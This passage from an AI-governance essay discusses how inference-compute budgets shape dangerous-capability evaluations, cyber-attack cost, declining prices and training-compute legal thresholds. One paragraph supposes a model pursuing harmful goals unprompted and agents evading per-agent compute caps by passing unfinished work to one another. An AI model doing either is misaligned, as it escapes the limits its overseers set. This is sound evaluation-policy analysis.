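In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra was the first to reach Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes expert-led tests in which Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI also built a test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra took control of the software much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer output tokens.

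The announcement's text doesn't give a token budget for these tests. This matters little for a finding that a model is above a threshold, because a working attack shows that Astra can produce one, however many tokens it used. It matters more for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI hadn't rated as Critical. Part of Astra's lead comes from efficiency, so Sol might do some of the same work with many more tokens. Running Sol on the same tests with a much larger budget would help show whether it is less efficient or unable to do the work.

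OpenAI added safeguards before it had a final result. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it determined on 7 August that Astra might be Critical and began to require monitoring whenever the model was used with tools, more than three weeks before it announced its conclusion. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the model activity it covers. It also kept many research workloads paused while it moved them to more secure systems.

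Anthropic took a similar approach in February 2026. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic published a report on sabotage risk anyway, so if its finding was wrong, it had already done at least some of the required work.

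### How much can a realistic attacker spend?

In a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown argues that single scores don't show trends that matter for safety. He proposes plotting performance against compute and updating preparedness frameworks to cover "realistic high-compute use".

One objection to testing with an enormous budget is that cost limits most misuse, so the test would reveal dangers that hardly anyone could bring about. Anthropic's weapons threshold partly reflects this concern by focusing on teams that would be "realistic for real-world threat actors". Brown also asks for realistic budgets, so the disagreement is about how much a realistic attacker can spend. That depends heavily on how many successes the attacker needs.

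Here are three invented attackers:

| Attacker | Money for AI | Successes needed | Most they can spend per success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A thief who takes $500 from each victim | Part of the takings | Hundreds | Less than $500 |
| A gang that holds company data to ransom | $50,000 | 5 | $10,000 |
| A weapons programme | $2 million | 1 | $2 million |

AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost less than $60 each, so even a thief could pay for several runs per victim. For hacking, then, realistic costs support testing with a budget well above the 2.5 million tokens AISI uses to follow trends.

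Ord argues that a model is less attractive to steal if it needs a lot of inference compute, because a thief who wants to run it on a large scale still has to pay for that compute. The cost is much less of an obstacle for someone who needs excellent performance on only a few tasks, such as finding information that would help them obtain a chemical or biological weapon.

An evaluator usually can't spend as much as the richest attackers. If every run fails, the average cost of a success is probably at least a third of the total spent, as explained earlier. So to show directly that a task is beyond the invented weapons programme, an evaluator would have to spend $6 million on failed runs at that one task. Showing that the model's score stopped rising long before the budget ran out is more practical, but gives weaker evidence.

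The argument for a modest budget is strongest when tokens aren't the main expense. Suppose the weapons programme must spend $50,000 on laboratory work to check each design a model proposes. Its $2 million pays for at most 40 checks, even if the tokens are free. If 1% of the designs work, the programme has about a 33% chance of finding one. A test that let the model propose 10,000 designs and counted any success would greatly exaggerate the danger. In hacking, by contrast, checking whether an attack has worked usually costs little.

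McFadyen and colleagues think evaluators need results for both small and large budgets. Results at large budgets show what well-resourced groups could achieve, while results at small ones show how accessible an ability is to everyone else. For example, two models might each complete a certain attack 60% of the time for $10,000, while only one of them also completes it half the time for $5. A wealthy attacker would find them about equally useful, but the model that works for $5 puts the attack within almost anyone's reach, which a test at $10,000 wouldn't reveal.

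The danger can also come from the model itself, if it pursues harmful goals without anyone asking it to. An attacker's finances are then irrelevant, because the model uses whatever compute its operator provides. A large AI company running thousands of agents provides a lot of compute, but it can limit how much each agent uses and test the model at that limit. This works only if agents can't get around the limit by passing unfinished work to one another.

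A developer could try the same approach with a public product by capping every run and testing at the cap. Users might get around the cap by starting a new run where the last one stopped. The cap would also stop applying if the developer released the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or somebody stole them. The right test depends on access, so OpenAI's framework suggests that testers include further training of the model if the company plans to release its weights.

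### How long a below-threshold finding stays valid

Work that is too expensive for an attacker today may soon be affordable. A MIRI post on inference scaling, written by fellow Fernando Ruiloba Portilla, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad set of benchmarks has fallen by a median factor of 73 per year. The post also cites an Epoch AI estimate with a median of 50 and a range from 9 to 900, depending on the benchmark.

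Suppose a model fails a test that allows $10,000 per attempt, and the evaluator is worried about attackers who can pay $100. If *C* is the largest amount tested, *A* is what the attackers can pay and prices fall by a factor of *f* each year, attackers can afford the tested budget after

*t* = ln(*C*/*A*) / ln *f*

years. After that, the test no longer shows what $100 can buy. The same formula gives the amount an evaluator has to test today for the finding to last a given time:

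| Yearly fall in price | How long a $10,000 test lasts | Budget needed for six months | Budget needed for one year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 times | 25 months | $300 | $900 |
| 50 times | 14 months | $710 | $5,000 |
| 73 times | 13 months | $850 | $7,300 |
| 900 times | 8 months | $3,000 | $90,000 |

Repeating the test often is cheaper than allowing a large safety margin. If prices fall by a factor of 50 each year, two tests six months apart would cost about $1,400 per attempt in total, while one test meant to last the whole year would cost $5,000. An expiry date also protects against a wrong price forecast, because the evaluator can use the new prices at each renewal.

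These rates are very uncertain. When MIRI's post gives more weight to the more precise estimates, the yearly factor is 32,000, mostly because OpenAI's o1 was so expensive. Without the group of results that includes o1, the factor is 27. The benchmarks behind the estimates may also not reflect the cost of a cyberattack.

The estimates follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score, which is often a new one. The price of running any one model may fall much more slowly. If it halves every year, $10,000 of work on that model will still cost more than $100 after six years. Better scaffolds could reduce the cost further by helping the same model succeed with fewer tokens. A developer deciding how to guard an old model needs the rate at which the cost of using that model falls, while a government preparing for the ability to spread needs the faster rate for the cheapest model that has it.

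Falling prices can also cause a system to meet a threshold that includes cost. Suppose AI models could replace Anthropic's researchers at ten times the cost of employing them. If prices fell by a factor of 50 per year, the models would cost only five times as much as the staff in about two months, and would then meet Anthropic's cost condition with no change in their capabilities.

Results at large budgets may also give an early warning about the next model. Ord describes a method in which a developer uses a lot of inference compute to get better answers from a model, then trains a new model to produce answers of that quality directly. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved by repeating this process. By the end, it could play at a professional level without searching through possible moves. Ord thinks it is unclear whether the method will work as well for language models. If it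 does, an ability that takes 50 million tokens today may take far fewer in the next model, and a developer who tests only at two million tokens would get no warning.

Anthropic's policy already includes something like an expiry date, because the company publishes a risk report every three to six months that covers all of its publicly deployed models, including older ones. If prices fell 50-fold a year, they would fall about sevenfold between reports six months apart. OpenAI's framework applies to new and updated deployments. Its examples of changes that call for a new assessment include releasing a model's weights and adding significant features, but not a fall in prices. But OpenAI promises to monitor elicitation techniques and reassess its evaluations as needed.

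### Legal thresholds based on training compute

Under some laws, whether a model needs closer attention depends on how much computation was used to train it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. The EU's AI Act places extra requirements on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's AI safety law, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Regulators chose this measure because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and because a developer can calculate it without running evaluations.

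Inference compute weakens that connection, because a model trained with less compute can partly make up for it by using more tokens. MIRI's post estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 (10^1.4) times as much inference compute to perform equally well. In its example, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to score 70% on a set of graduate-level science questions, and models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. That is only about 14 times as many tokens, so the example doesn't match the estimate it is meant to illustrate. Both figures fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's earlier estimate of 10 to 100 times.

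The example counts tokens, but a smaller model needs less computation per token. If the model with less training is a third the size of the other, 14 times as many tokens take only about five times as much computation.

Suppose a developer trains a model just under the EU threshold, and a model trained with ten times as much compute can do a harmful task for $10. If the exchange rate holds for that task, the smaller model could do it for between $140 and $250 at the same price per token. A company with millions of customers would be unlikely to accept that increase, but an attacker who needs only one success probably would. The threshold would then miss a model that the attacker could use to cause harm.

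Ord gives a more extreme example, in which a model trained with 10^24 FLOP matches one trained with 10^27 by using 10,000 times as much inference compute. Applying MIRI's estimate three times gives a factor of about 16,000, and applying the ratio from its example gives about 3,000, so Ord's number is plausible as an exchange rate between training and inference compute. It is much less clear that a small model can make up so large a difference at all.

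MIRI's post finds that extra tokens bring diminishing returns for models from every period it examines. Models trained with more compute also score higher at any given token budget. Ord accepts that performance often stops improving at some point, but notes that developers keep pushing that point further out. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini.

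The exchange rate between extra tokens and training compute also depends on the task. MIRI's post compares two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, the larger of which used nine times as much training compute. For each additional token, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one on a scientific programming benchmark, while the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench, a test of agents. The larger model generally gained more per token on harder benchmarks. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, but if this one holds for other models, extra tokens are a poorer substitute for training on the difficult tasks that danger thresholds usually concern.

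Ord suggests two ways to adapt the law. A regulator could keep the threshold of 10^26 FLOP and add a lower one, such as 10^24, for models further trained to use a lot of inference compute. This would catch more of the relevant models but make the rules more complicated and the boundary less clear. Or regulators could rely more on capability evaluations that assume a large inference budget. Ord writes that the EU's AI Act would allow this but California's law would not.

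Companies already use both rules based on training compute and rules based on capability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under laws such as the AI Act, depends on legal compute thresholds, while its Preparedness Framework doesn't. Training compute is useful for deciding which models to examine first, since the most capable models are probably still those trained with a lot of it. A law based on capability evaluations would also have to specify the budget evaluators must use, or developers could keep their models' scores below the threshold by ending tests early.
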